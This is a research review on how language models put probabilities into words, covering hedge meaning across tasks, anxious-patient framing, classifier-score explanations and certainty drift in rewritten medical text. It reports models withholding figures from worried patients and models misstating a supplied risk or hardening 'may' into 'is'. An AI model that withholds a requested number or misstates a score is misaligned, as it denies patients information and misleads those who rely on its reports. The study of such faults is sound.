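Across the four chatbots, severity multiplied the odds of abstaining by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so the rate of abstaining rose by a smaller factor. Claude, for example, abstained on 19% of calm questions and about 43% of anxious ones. Its rate a little more than doubled, while its odds rose from 0.23 to 0.75, or about 3.2 times. ChatGPT and Gemini already abstained so often that their rates had little room to rise.

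Anxious questions also got answers that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Jackson and colleagues see a possible benefit, since the chatbots may be adapting to what a worried person needs. But most patients in the health review wanted numbers, and the people who sounded most worried in this experiment were the least likely to get them.

A chatbot can reasonably decline to give a single figure when a patient asks what "common" means, because the word has no agreed meaning. But if a classifier has supplied a score of 15% and the chatbot's message says "unlikely", a patient who asks for the percentage should be told 15%, since that is what the message was meant to convey. Jackson and colleagues didn't test this case, so their results don't show whether a chatbot with the score in its prompt would also withhold it.

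In the second experiment, the chatbots could not abstain. Four chatbots and ten terms made 40 pairs, and the number changed significantly with severity or anxious wording in 33 of them. About two would do so by chance at the usual threshold. Context therefore affected the numbers these chatbots gave for the words, but the published letter doesn't report the direction or size of the changes, and some may be tiny. Gemini gave 20% for "unlikely" every time at baseline, and when answers vary that little, a statistical test can detect a shift of a percentage point or two, too small for a patient to notice.

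Studies of people don't clearly show the direction of the effect either. In the experiments that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises, people interpret verbal hedges as higher probabilities when the outcome is more severe, but in the health review they interpret them as slightly lower ones.

The simulated-score study is the better evidence on severity because its models had to choose phrases for numbers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that context changed the ordering scores of most models, though GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected, and that higher stakes had no consistent effect. None of their six contexts included a frightened patient, and the contexts did not isolate severity because the model's role and whether the event was welcome changed along with the stakes. The cancer prompt cast the model as a doctor deciding whether to start chemotherapy, the betting prompt as a gambler,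 and the restaurant prompt as someone giving recommendations.

### Statements that a model believes

A language model can also have what amounts to an opinion on what it is describing. Belem, Kelly and colleagues tested whether such opinions affect how models interpret other people's probability phrases in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024). In a typical prompt, a named person believed it was "likely" that some statement was true, and the model was asked what probability that person had in mind. The model should ignore whether the statement is true, because the question is about the person's belief.

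The researchers first used 60 statements that nobody could check, such as whether the speaker's boss owns a blue car. They combined these with 14 phrases and gave them to 94 people and ten models. An answer's score was the percentage of people's answers that matched it, so if 25% of people put "likely" at 70%, an answer of 70% scored 25. GPT-4 averaged 24.4 and a typical person 17.6. Seven of the ten models scored higher than a typical person, much as Maloney and colleagues had found for GPT-4.

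The next test used 60 general-knowledge statements, half true and half false. In one pair, the first statement was that Great Britain borders no other country and the second was that it borders two. Agreement with the original human answers fell for all ten models, by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 points for a second group of people. The six best models gave numbers averaging 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the speakers had used the same phrases. The difference was much smaller for people.

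To confirm that the models could tell true statements from false ones, the researchers asked four models directly whether the statements were true. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were right about all of the true statements and at least 93% of the false ones. "Belief" here means only that a model labels a statement as true when asked.

The effect varied widely across phrases. For "possible", the difference between true and false statements was 49.5 points. If that figure and the 7.0 average cover the same models, "possible" alone accounts for half of the average, since 49.5 divided by 14 phrases is about 3.5. The other 13 phrases would then differ by only about 3.7 points on average. "Possible" fits such a wide range of probabilities that a model's own opinion may influence its answer more than it would with "very unlikely". This also seems to support Kent's advice to avoid "possible" when the odds are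 known.

Two further checks supported the finding. With 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models still gave significantly higher numbers for true statements, by 6 to 17 points. When the researchers considered the full spread of possible answers instead of only the most probable one, the differences were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a related weakness in which models may fail to acknowledge that a user holds a mistaken belief. In both cases, a model has to distinguish what someone else thinks from what is true.

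### Reporting a score the model disagrees with

A medical chatbot may well have grounds for its own estimate of a patient's risk. For example, the model that had the patient's notes put her risk at 60% when the classifier's score was 15%. The reading experiment suggests that the chatbot's own estimate could affect its wording, but doesn't show in which direction.

One possibility is that the model looks for a phrase whose meaning, as it reads it, matches the score. Let h(w) be its usual reading of a phrase w, and suppose that believing in the disease raises every reading by δ. The model then wants

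h(w) + δ = p, so h(w) = p − δ.

With a score of 15% and a δ of seven points, a model that suspects disease picks a phrase that it would normally read as 8%. Its suspicion weakens the wording, so it would call disease "very unlikely" where a neutral model would write "unlikely".

The other possibility is that the model blends its own estimate b into the risk that it puts into words:

conveyed risk = p + λ(b − p),

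where λ is the weight of its own opinion. If λ is 0.2 and b is 60%, the model words the 15% score as if it were 24%. Now the opinion makes the wording stronger, and it carries the patient over a treatment threshold of 20%. Both effects could also occur together and partly cancel.

The 2024 paper contains one example of a model choosing words, and it resembles blending. The researchers gave ChatGPT two similar passages, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable", and asked for headlines. For the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". When asked, ChatGPT agreed with the first claim and disagreed with the second. Many readers would welcome the weaker vaccine headline, and training related to health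 misinformation may have produced it. But if a chatbot treated a risk score the same way, the patient would receive a mixture of the classifier's estimate and the chatbot's own, presented as the classifier's.

Some of the same researchers later looked for this effect and didn't find it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had newer models rewrite scientific findings, and measured both whether the rewritten text sounded more or less certain than the original and how far the models supported or opposed each claim. The link between the two was negligible, with a rank correlation of about −0.1. Blending would have produced a clearly positive correlation, because models would have strengthened the claims they supported.

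This is better evidence than a single pair of headlines, and it concerns writing, as the reporting task does. It does not rule out an effect in medicine. The sources were published findings, which may seldom conflict strongly with a model's beliefs, so there may have been little disagreement to detect. The findings also expressed certainty in words, with no number that the model had to match.

A model's own risk estimate may also shift towards the score before it writes anything. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), researchers kept a patient's clinical evidence the same but told the models that the risk of needing a ventilator had earlier been estimated at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The models' own estimates rose with the earlier estimate, and misleading values made their predictions less accurate. The effect was similar in size when the models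 predicted problems with circulation.

A classifier's score in the prompt could well have the same effect. In the blending formula, it would bring b closer to p, so the difference between them would affect the wording less. That is convenient if the chatbot only has to report the score, but it is a drawback if a hospital also wants the chatbot to notice when a score looks wrong, because a mistaken 15% would make the chatbot less likely to object.

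### Evidence from newer models

The four chatbots in Jackson and colleagues' study and the ten models in the 2024 belief experiment are several generations old. Petridis and colleagues tested much newer models, but they presented each phrase on its own, with no statement the model might believe and no patient to reassure, so we can't tell from their results whether either effect persists in newer models.

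The closest recent test of anxious wording concerns treatment advice. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 67 patients with unburst brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro read each case in four versions with the same clinical facts: a clinician's description, a neutral account in the patient's voice, and two versions that added a sentence about the patient's fear, either of treatment or of leaving the aneurysm alone. Each model answered five times per version, and the study used the majority answer.

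The table shows the number of cases, out of 67, in which a model didn't commit to treating or not treating. The researchers call such an answer a hedge, a narrower use of the word than usual.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clinician's description | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| patient, neutral | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| patient afraid of treatment | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| patient afraid of no treatment | 7 | 6 | 0 |

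Framing the question around fear of treatment moved Claude from recommending treatment to a noncommittal answer in ten cases, and never the other way. The same framing made Gemini more decisive and hardly changed GPT-5.4's answers.

A patient's fear of surgery is a legitimate reason to hesitate over recommending it, so Claude's shift isn't necessarily a mistake. But the fear has no bearing on the probability that an aneurysm will burst, and a model that softened a risk estimate because of it would be misstating the risk to suit the patient's feelings. Narayan and colleagues supplied no risk score and didn't examine probability phrases, so their study doesn't show whether that happens.

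They did count hedging words in the replies to fearful patients. GPT-5.4 used 1.35 per 100 words when the patient feared treatment and 1.03 when she feared going without it, a difference of about one hedging word in every three replies, which were each just under 100 words long. Gemini opened with sympathy in 85% of replies to patients who feared going without treatment, and those replies contained more confident wording than any other set in the comparison. Such replies could make a risk sound more certain without changing the probability phrase.

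None of these studies tested the reporting task itself with the score fixed at 15% and patient notes that pointed towards the disease in some cases and away from it in others. GPT-5.4 was steady across the six simulated contexts, which is encouraging, but those prompts described no particular patient and gave the model little reason to doubt the classifier.

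## Whether a model's hedges keep one meaning across tasks

A hospital that uses one language model to report several kinds of risk needs "unlikely" to mean the same thing in every report. GPT-5.4 kept its phrases in order across six simulated contexts, but most of the evidence comes from a different task, in which researchers ask a model factual questions, estimate its internal confidence in each answer, and compare that estimate with the hedges in its wording.

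### Scoring hedges against the model's own confidence

*MetaFaith* uses the faithfulness score F, which Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They defined an answer's decisiveness as how likely a reader would think it is to be correct, judging only by its wording, and had another language model estimate this. To measure confidence, they asked the same question 20 more times and counted how many new answers contradicted the original.

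Suppose a model names the director of a film, and 8 of the 20 new answers name someone else. Its confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. If it states the name without a hedge, its decisiveness is 1, and F = 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. Adding "probably", which people read as about 0.7, would raise F to 0.9.

A model that never hedges can get a misleadingly high average F if many of the questions are easy, because its confidence on those will be high. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal bands of confidence, average F within each band, and average the ten results. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. The table gives the cMFG of five simple ways of choosing words, calculated at the midpoint of each band.

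| Wording | F at confidence 0.05 | F at 0.35 | F at 0.95 | cMFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always fully decisive | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| exactly backwards (decisive when unsure) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| random, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| always "about even" | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| always matches confidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a model is always decisive, F equals its confidence, so the average is (0.05 + 0.15 + … + 0.95)/10 = 0.5. This is why 0.5 is the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence. The researchers also give 0.5 as the score for random decisiveness, but that is true only if the model picks between the two extremes. Other unrelated wording can score up to 0.75, so a score between 0.5 and 0.75 is weak evidence that a model's hedges reflect its confidence.

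The 2024 study tested five models from Google and OpenAI. With an ordinary prompt they scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they didn't hedge at all, even when their repeated answers conflicted. Asking them to hedge uncertain answers raised the top score to 0.70, achieved by Gemini Ultra. Even in the best cases, how decisively the models answered was only weakly correlated with their confidence, so some of the gain probably came from hedging more often, whether or not the answer was uncertain.

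*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, and most of the models still did poorly. It also found that the 2024 method's decisiveness scores correlated at only 0.21 with people's ratings, compared with 0.67 for its own method. This makes the 2024 scores for hedged answers less reliable. It matters less for the ordinary prompt, since a judge can easily recognise an answer with no hedge.

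### The argument for a private code

F and cMFG both score a model's words by how people read them. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.8, readers would misunderstand it and F would be low. The word would still carry information, because a developer could work out what "perhaps" stands for and have software replace it with "80%" before anyone saw the answer.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) argue for judging a model's hedges by its own usage, because people don't agree on what these words mean either. They don't consider departing from the human average a serious fault if the model is consistent. For the hedges to be useful, they argue, each word has to keep roughly the same value from task to task, and different words need clearly different values.

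One study measured each epistemic marker by the accuracy of the answers that contained it. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 150 of them are right, the marker's value is 75%. The study calculated these values for seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets that covered general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. It then used the values to predict accuracy on new questions, and compared these predictions with the percentages the models gave when asked for one.

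| Source of the predicted accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|
| marker values from the same dataset | 8 points |
| marker values from another dataset | 18 points |
| a percentage stated by the model | 17 points |

For every model except GPT-4o, decoding its hedges within a single dataset worked better than asking it for a percentage. But a small error within one dataset doesn't prove that the hedges differ in meaning. If a model is right 70% of the time and picks its hedges at random, every hedge will have a value of about 70%, and these values will predict the model's accuracy on similar questions very well.

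The order of the markers is more informative, and it changed a lot between datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even within mathematics, the correlation between an easy and a hard set of problems was only 0.38 for one model and 0.26 for another.

Chance explains some of the instability, because the main analysis included markers that appeared as few as ten times. However, the average rank correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues raised the minimum to 100.

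Accuracy is also an imperfect test of whether a hedge has a consistent meaning for the model. Suppose a model writes "probably" whenever its confidence is 0.7, but it is overconfident about law. Its answers with "probably" might be right 70% of the time in science and 40% of the time in law. The marker's value would differ by 30 percentage points between the two fields, even though the model used the word the same way in both. In the experiment, a marker's value tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset.

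### Marker internal confidence

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoided this problem by comparing markers with confidence instead of accuracy. They define a marker's internal confidence as the average confidence of the model in the sentences that contain it. For a marker E that appears in S sentences,

MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s), summed over those sentences,

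where conf(s) is the share of 20 further responses that agree with the sentence (a response that doesn't settle the matter counts as half). The value doesn't depend on how people read the marker or on whether the answers are right. Sentences without a hedge count as having a marker of their own, "no hedge".

The researchers tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families on 11 datasets and summarised each model's usage with seven metrics. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

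| Metric | What it measures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| ID-MAE | average gap between a marker's value and the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| CD-MAE | the same gap when the marker's value comes from another dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| M-AvgCV | coefficient of variation of one marker's values across datasets | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| D-AvgCV | coefficient of variation of all the markers' values within a dataset | 0.08 to 0.29 |
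| MRC | rank correlation of the markers between datasets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| MAC | correlation between a marker's value and the model's accuracy across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| MCC | correlation between a marker's value and cMFG across datasets | −0.66 to 0.68 |

A model that used hedges consistently in its own way would score low on the first three metrics, high on D-AvgCV and near 1 on MRC. The models came closest to this within a single dataset. GPT-5's marker values differed from its confidence by an average of 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 on a different one.

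For 12 of the 13 models, a single marker's value varied more between datasets (M-AvgCV) than different markers' values varied within one dataset (D-AvgCV). The gap is often small, and the two metrics cover slightly different sets of markers, but a reader who doesn't know the task can hardly tell whether a word signals lower confidence or a harder dataset.

The values for Qwen3 32B make this concrete.

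| Dataset | probably | likely | might | possibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (spotting invented answers) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| PopQA (facts about often obscure people and works) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| SelfAware (some questions have no answer) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

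A developer who used SelfAware to work out what the model's hedges mean would translate "possibly" as 89%. That would be 65 points too high on HaluEval, where the model's average confidence when it used the word was 24%. The model was also much more confident when it used "possibly" on SelfAware than when it used "probably" on PopQA.

### How much order survives

The rank correlations look much better than those in the 2025 study, with a median of 0.77 across the 13 models, but this is partly because "no hedge" is counted as a marker. Suppose two datasets share only "no hedge", "likely" and "possibly". If "no hedge" has the highest value in both but the other two swap places, the rank correlation is still 0.5, even though the order of the actual hedges has reversed.

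When Liu and Cohan removed "no hedge", the median fell to 0.39. GPT-5 dropped from 0.83 to 0.33 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.68 to 0.80. For most models, then, the presence of a hedge is a fairly dependable signal, but the choice of hedge is much less dependable.

The result may understate how consistent common words are. Qwen3 32B's correlation fell to 0.27, but its value for "probably" was higher than its value for "possibly" on all 11 datasets. Its less common markers may cause much of the disorder.

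One explanation is that models use hedges relative to what is normal for the task. On SelfAware, Qwen3 32B's value of 0.89 for "possibly" is high in absolute terms but near the bottom of the range for its markers, so the word may mean "less sure than usual". People similarly read "likely" as a higher probability for a headache than for a seizure. The positive correlation between marker values and accuracy fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

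Larger models tended to have more stable marker values, but those values also tended to be closer together, and words that all mean nearly the same thing will be stable without being informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the lowest variation both between datasets (0.11) and between markers (0.08). If its average value were 0.85, the markers within a dataset would typically differ from that average by only about seven percentage points.

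Telling the models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence didn't help either. The markers' values moved closer together in all four models given this prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, D-AvgCV fell from 0.29 to 0.13. *MetaFaith* had found that similar prompts improve F, so a prompt can make a model's hedges fit human readings better while making them less distinct by the model's own standard.

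If a model uses hedges in its own way, a developer with one narrow task and enough examples could still build a table of what each hedge means. This doesn't work for a general chatbot, because its users ask about subjects as different as medicine, law and film trivia and don't have a table for each.

### Whether the confidence estimate is right

Some of the apparent instability may come from how researchers measure confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three confidence estimates on the same written reasoning. RCC combines the model's internal activations with the probabilities of the words it chose. DeepConf measures how strongly the model favoured its leading candidates for each next word. The third restarts the reasoning from each step and checks how often the new continuation agrees with the original.

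The estimates disagreed about which model was more confident. The table shows their averages on HLE, a set of very hard expert questions.

| Model | RCC | DeepConf | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

QwQ was the more confident model according to RCC and repeated sampling, but the less confident one according to DeepConf. The confidence levels depend partly on arbitrary choices, such as dividing DeepConf's raw score by eight to fit it between 0 and 1. Rank correlations largely avoid that problem, but they differed too. Across whole pieces of reasoning, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 with DeepConf and 0.10 with repeated sampling. The wording could therefore appear to follow confidence moderately well or hardly at all, depending on how confidence is estimated.

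Gani and colleagues also had to change cMFG, because the models' confidence stayed within a narrow range and left many of the ten bands nearly empty. Their version, cMFG*, covers only the range a model uses. The models in their main comparison scored between about 0.65 and 0.79, but these scores aren't comparable with the old baseline of 0.5, because constant wording can score much higher over a narrow range. If a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 0.9, for example, constant wording with a decisiveness of 0.75 is never more than 0.15 away from it and scores about 0.93.

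Training a model to reason at length can also change its hedging without changing its confidence. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning examples had an average decisiveness of 0.46, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary version. Its confidence was slightly higher on both of the researchers' estimates. The trained version wrote more hesitations and self-corrections, but they didn't reflect greater uncertainty. They appeared in the model's working, which a patient might never see, so the result is weaker evidence about hedges in a final message.

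### When the number is in the prompt

The main lesson of these studies for risk scores is that a hedge's meaning may change between tasks. If a model chooses hedges relative to what is normal for a task, it might call a 15% risk "unlikely" for a common complaint and "a real possibility" for a rare disease. Ordering scores can't detect this shift, but a tester can look for it by comparing the risk scores behind each phrase across tasks, without estimating the model's confidence.

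In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that faithful wording is achievable because a model only has to detect its confidence, say 0.6, and choose a hedge to match, without determining whether its answer is true. A model that answers from memory can lack a usable signal of its confidence, or have one and choose the wrong words, and a low F doesn't show which failure occurred.

When a model reports a classifier's score, the 15% is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to detect anything about itself. Poor self-knowledge therefore can't explain why a model would call that risk "likely", or why some models ordered the simulated risks poorly when the prompt gave the correct number. Conversely, GPT-5.4's success at ordering them doesn't show that it can describe its own confidence.

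## What happens to a stated risk in longer text

A model that picks the right phrase for a 15% risk can still mislead the patient with the surrounding text. She is more likely to read the phrase within a paragraph of reasons and advice than on its own, and another model may summarise or simplify that paragraph before it reaches her. Researchers have mostly studied these stages separately, either checking the explanations that models write for a classifier's output or measuring how much certainty a text gains or loses when a model rewrites it.

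### Explaining a classifier's decision

A risk score doesn't come with reasons, so developers often add a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered it. The most common one, SHAP, gives every input a positive or negative number. Few loan applicants could understand "loan amount, +0.33", so some developers have a language model explain these numbers in words.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system of this kind and audited its output. They trained a classifier that combined four tree-based models and a neural network on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They then averaged the results of SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to cases close to the applicant's. They gave the four strongest factors to phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, along with the probability of default, a risk level (HIGH, MODERATE or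 LOW) and the borrower's details.

The audit checked whether the explanation mentioned only factors from the prompt's list, got the direction of each one right, and included the strongest. Pratama and Tseng applied these checks to the case of a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The classifier estimated a 94% risk of default.

| Factor | Effect on the score | Effect according to phi-2 |
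|---|---|---|
| loan amount | raised it | not mentioned |
| renting | raised it | raised it |
| venture loan | lowered it | raised it |
| income | lowered it | raised it |
| age | lowered it | raised it |

The explanation failed all three checks. It left out the loan amount, which had about three times the effect of any other factor, and it reversed three of the four directions it gave. Age wasn't on the prompt's list, so the prompt gave phi-2 the correct direction for at most two of those three. Pratama and Tseng think the model's general associations about who defaults overrode the evidence in the prompt.

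The paper states explicitly that this single case doesn't provide a failure rate. The case also shows little about how the model puts a probability into words, because Phi-2 correctly called the risk "high" but could have copied the word from the prompt. "High" is also much vaguer than 94%, since it applies to every score in the top band.

The score itself was unreliable. The classifier's calibration error was 0.117, more than twice the limit Pratama and Tseng had set, and changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted probability by nearly eight percentage points on average.

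Newer models make false statements too. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explain unfavourable predictions about 400 people in credit, employment and education. The prompt gave each person's predicted probability and the three factors that mattered most. Certain values in a person's data led models to write plausible but false statements. Those values were more common in some social groups, so the errors were too. Using a more faithful model removed this difference.

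The models also explained less to some groups, or described their cases more negatively, when the prompt disclosed attributes such as sex, age or race. Two applicants told that their risk is 70% could therefore form different impressions of how bad that is.

### Testing the reasons or the probability

Giving a model the reasons is much safer than asking it to work them out. Geng and colleagues tested both with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two classifiers trained on data from the lender LendingClub. When the prompt contained all 24 factors in order of importance and the models only had to copy them, they made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, when Claude changed "delinquencies in the past two years" to "delinquencies in the past two months".

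In the harder task, the models saw the borrower's details and the probability of default, but not the ranking, and had to name the four most important factors. The table shows the average share of the four factors that they identified correctly. XGBoost is a tree-based classifier. The examples were two other borrowers, shown with the correct answers.

| Classifier and prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
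|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression, no examples | 20% | 6% | 7% |
| logistic regression, two examples | 52% | 42% | 18% |
| XGBoost, no examples | 21% | 23% | 10% |
| XGBoost, two examples | 38% | 32% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 factors at random would give about 17%. Without examples, half of the results were worse than that. The models probably chose factors that matter in lending generally rather than the ones these classifiers relied on.

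The models returned only a list of names, so their near-perfect copying doesn't show that they could write a faithful explanation. They never had to state a direction or a probability in a sentence, and phi-2 failed at that kind of task even though its prompt included the directions.

Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, avoided the handover by training one model to produce both the probability and the explanation. The number therefore comes from inside the language model, unlike a score from an upstream classifier. Their version of Llama 3.1 8B reads a hospital discharge note, and a small added network turns its internal state into a probability that the patient will die within 30 or 90 days. The model then writes its reasoning and ends with a label, "alive" or "death". Training minimises

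L = L_text + L_probability,

the sum of the errors in the text and in the prediction. The first term is essential. When the researchers trained a model on the prediction alone, it eventually wrote strings of nonsense such as "Pom Pomuppy".

The text and the probability usually agreed. When one patient's text ended in "death" and another's ended in "alive", the first had the higher probability of death in 98% of pairs in the 30-day task and 96% in the 90-day task. A second language model also read each explanation without its label and guessed which label it supported. The guess contradicted the actual label in fewer than 0.2% of cases. In a separate task, judging whether a study supported a claim, the guess contradicted the label in 4.8% of cases.

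These are good results, but neither measure shows how strongly the text expresses the risk. Suppose three patients have probabilities of death of 2%, 15% and 60%. If the model writes "alive" for the first and "death" for the other two, no pair is in the wrong order, so the agreement is perfect, even though the model has predicted death for a patient with a 15% risk. If it writes "death" only for the third, the agreement is still perfect, but the patients with 2% and 15% risks get the same label.

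Automatic checkers can also miss a misstated risk. The one in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the rank, direction and value of each factor from an explanation and compares them with the SHAP results. If they all match, it reports that the explanation is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". An explanation that called a 15% risk "very high" could still get this message.

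| Study | Reasons | Direction | Strength of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Pratama and Tseng | yes | yes, for each reason | no, the prompt supplied the risk level |
| Yoon and colleagues | only whether they fit the label | yes, for the overall prediction | no |

None of these studies tested whether a probability phrase in an explanation matched the score. The best evidence on that still comes from experiments in which models picked a phrase from a list.

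### Certainty gained in rewriting

Once a hedge is in a text, a model that rewrites the text may change it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem and colleagues measured how often this happens. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, then rewriting a text x as y changes it by

δ = c(y) − c(x).

Certainty distortion is the share of texts for which δ isn't zero. The researchers estimated only the direction and rough size of the change, by asking GPT-5.4 mini which of two unlabelled texts sounded more confident. They asked once with the texts in each order and counted contradictory answers as ties.

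Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which the researchers had selected for their uncertain wording. The table shows the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
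| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most models increased the certainty of sentences about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it. Llama was an exception and reduced the certainty of the X-ray sentences more often than it increased it.

The judge is about as good as a person at this task, which is a modest standard. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average opinion of 129 people, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. But when a simpler version of the judge compared 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it found a difference in 13 of them. The lowest figure in the table, 12.5%, may therefore be mostly noise, but the figures for news are far too high to be explained by noise.

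Many of the changes are also small. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear differences, the figures for news fell to between 4% and 16%, but four of the five models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

Saving words does not seem to fully explain why models drop hedges. Shorter rewrites tended to sound more certain, but when the researchers looked only at news rewrites whose length differed from the original by at most one word, several models still made about 45–55% of the findings sound more certain. A model can strengthen a claim without shortening it, as when Gemini paraphrased "we show" as "our analysis proves".

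Larger models still had this problem. GPT-5.4 put simulated risks in almost perfect order when it chose phrases from a list, but when it paraphrased X-ray sentences, it made 16% of them more certain and 3% less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the X-ray sentences, almost as many as Haiku. Always choosing the most probable next word made distortion worse in the science tasks, so a setting that makes a model more consistent could also make its hedges less accurate.

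Prompting helped, but mainly by balancing the errors. The researchers added instructions to preserve the meaning, then not to hallucinate, then to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrased findings and from 64% to 42% for news. The models then weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, so measuring only the average change would make the prompts look successful even though a patient could still read "is" where the original said "may".

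### Repeated rewriting

Text in a hospital may pass through several rewrites. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For scientific findings, most of the distortion appeared in the first round. For X-ray sentences, it kept growing, and almost all of it made the sentences more certain. Claude Haiku made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five.

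In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". In another, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became evidence of "infiltration", which sounds like an established finding. The X-ray sentences contain about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so a model has more chances to weaken one at each step.

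If each round had independently strengthened 20% of the remaining sentences, 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) would have been strengthened after five rounds. The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that some sentences are much more likely to be strengthened than others, although a later round can also undo an earlier change.

### Summaries and patient letters

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested longer documents and more realistic tasks. They collected 1,200 passages from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and used rules to find 9,184 pairs of a finding and the wording that shows its certainty, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". Each pair has one of five certainty levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, or mentioned only as something to check. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample of pairs to be correct.

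Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, then wrote a summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. They did this once with an ordinary prompt and once with a guarded prompt that included an instruction not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

The researchers first counted how many findings the new text still mentioned. For those, they calculated four rates:

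- the original level of certainty stayed the same
- the model removed the hedge and presented the finding as definite
- the wording moved towards certainty but kept a hedge
- the wording became less certain.

The table averages the results of the three models.

| Text and prompt | Finding still mentioned | Same certainty | Hedge removed | More certain, still hedged | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
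| patient letter, ordinary | 42% | 37% | 43% | 4% | 2% |
| patient letter, guarded | 45% | 46% | 37% | 4% | 2% |
| clinician's summary, ordinary | 53% | 44% | 39% | 5% | 2% |
| clinician's summary, guarded | 63% | 60% | 26% | 4% | 2% |

When the models changed the certainty of a finding, they usually dropped the hedge altogether. The guarded prompt helped much more with summaries than with letters. Gemini's summaries with the guarded prompt did best, but only 63% of the findings they included kept their original certainty.

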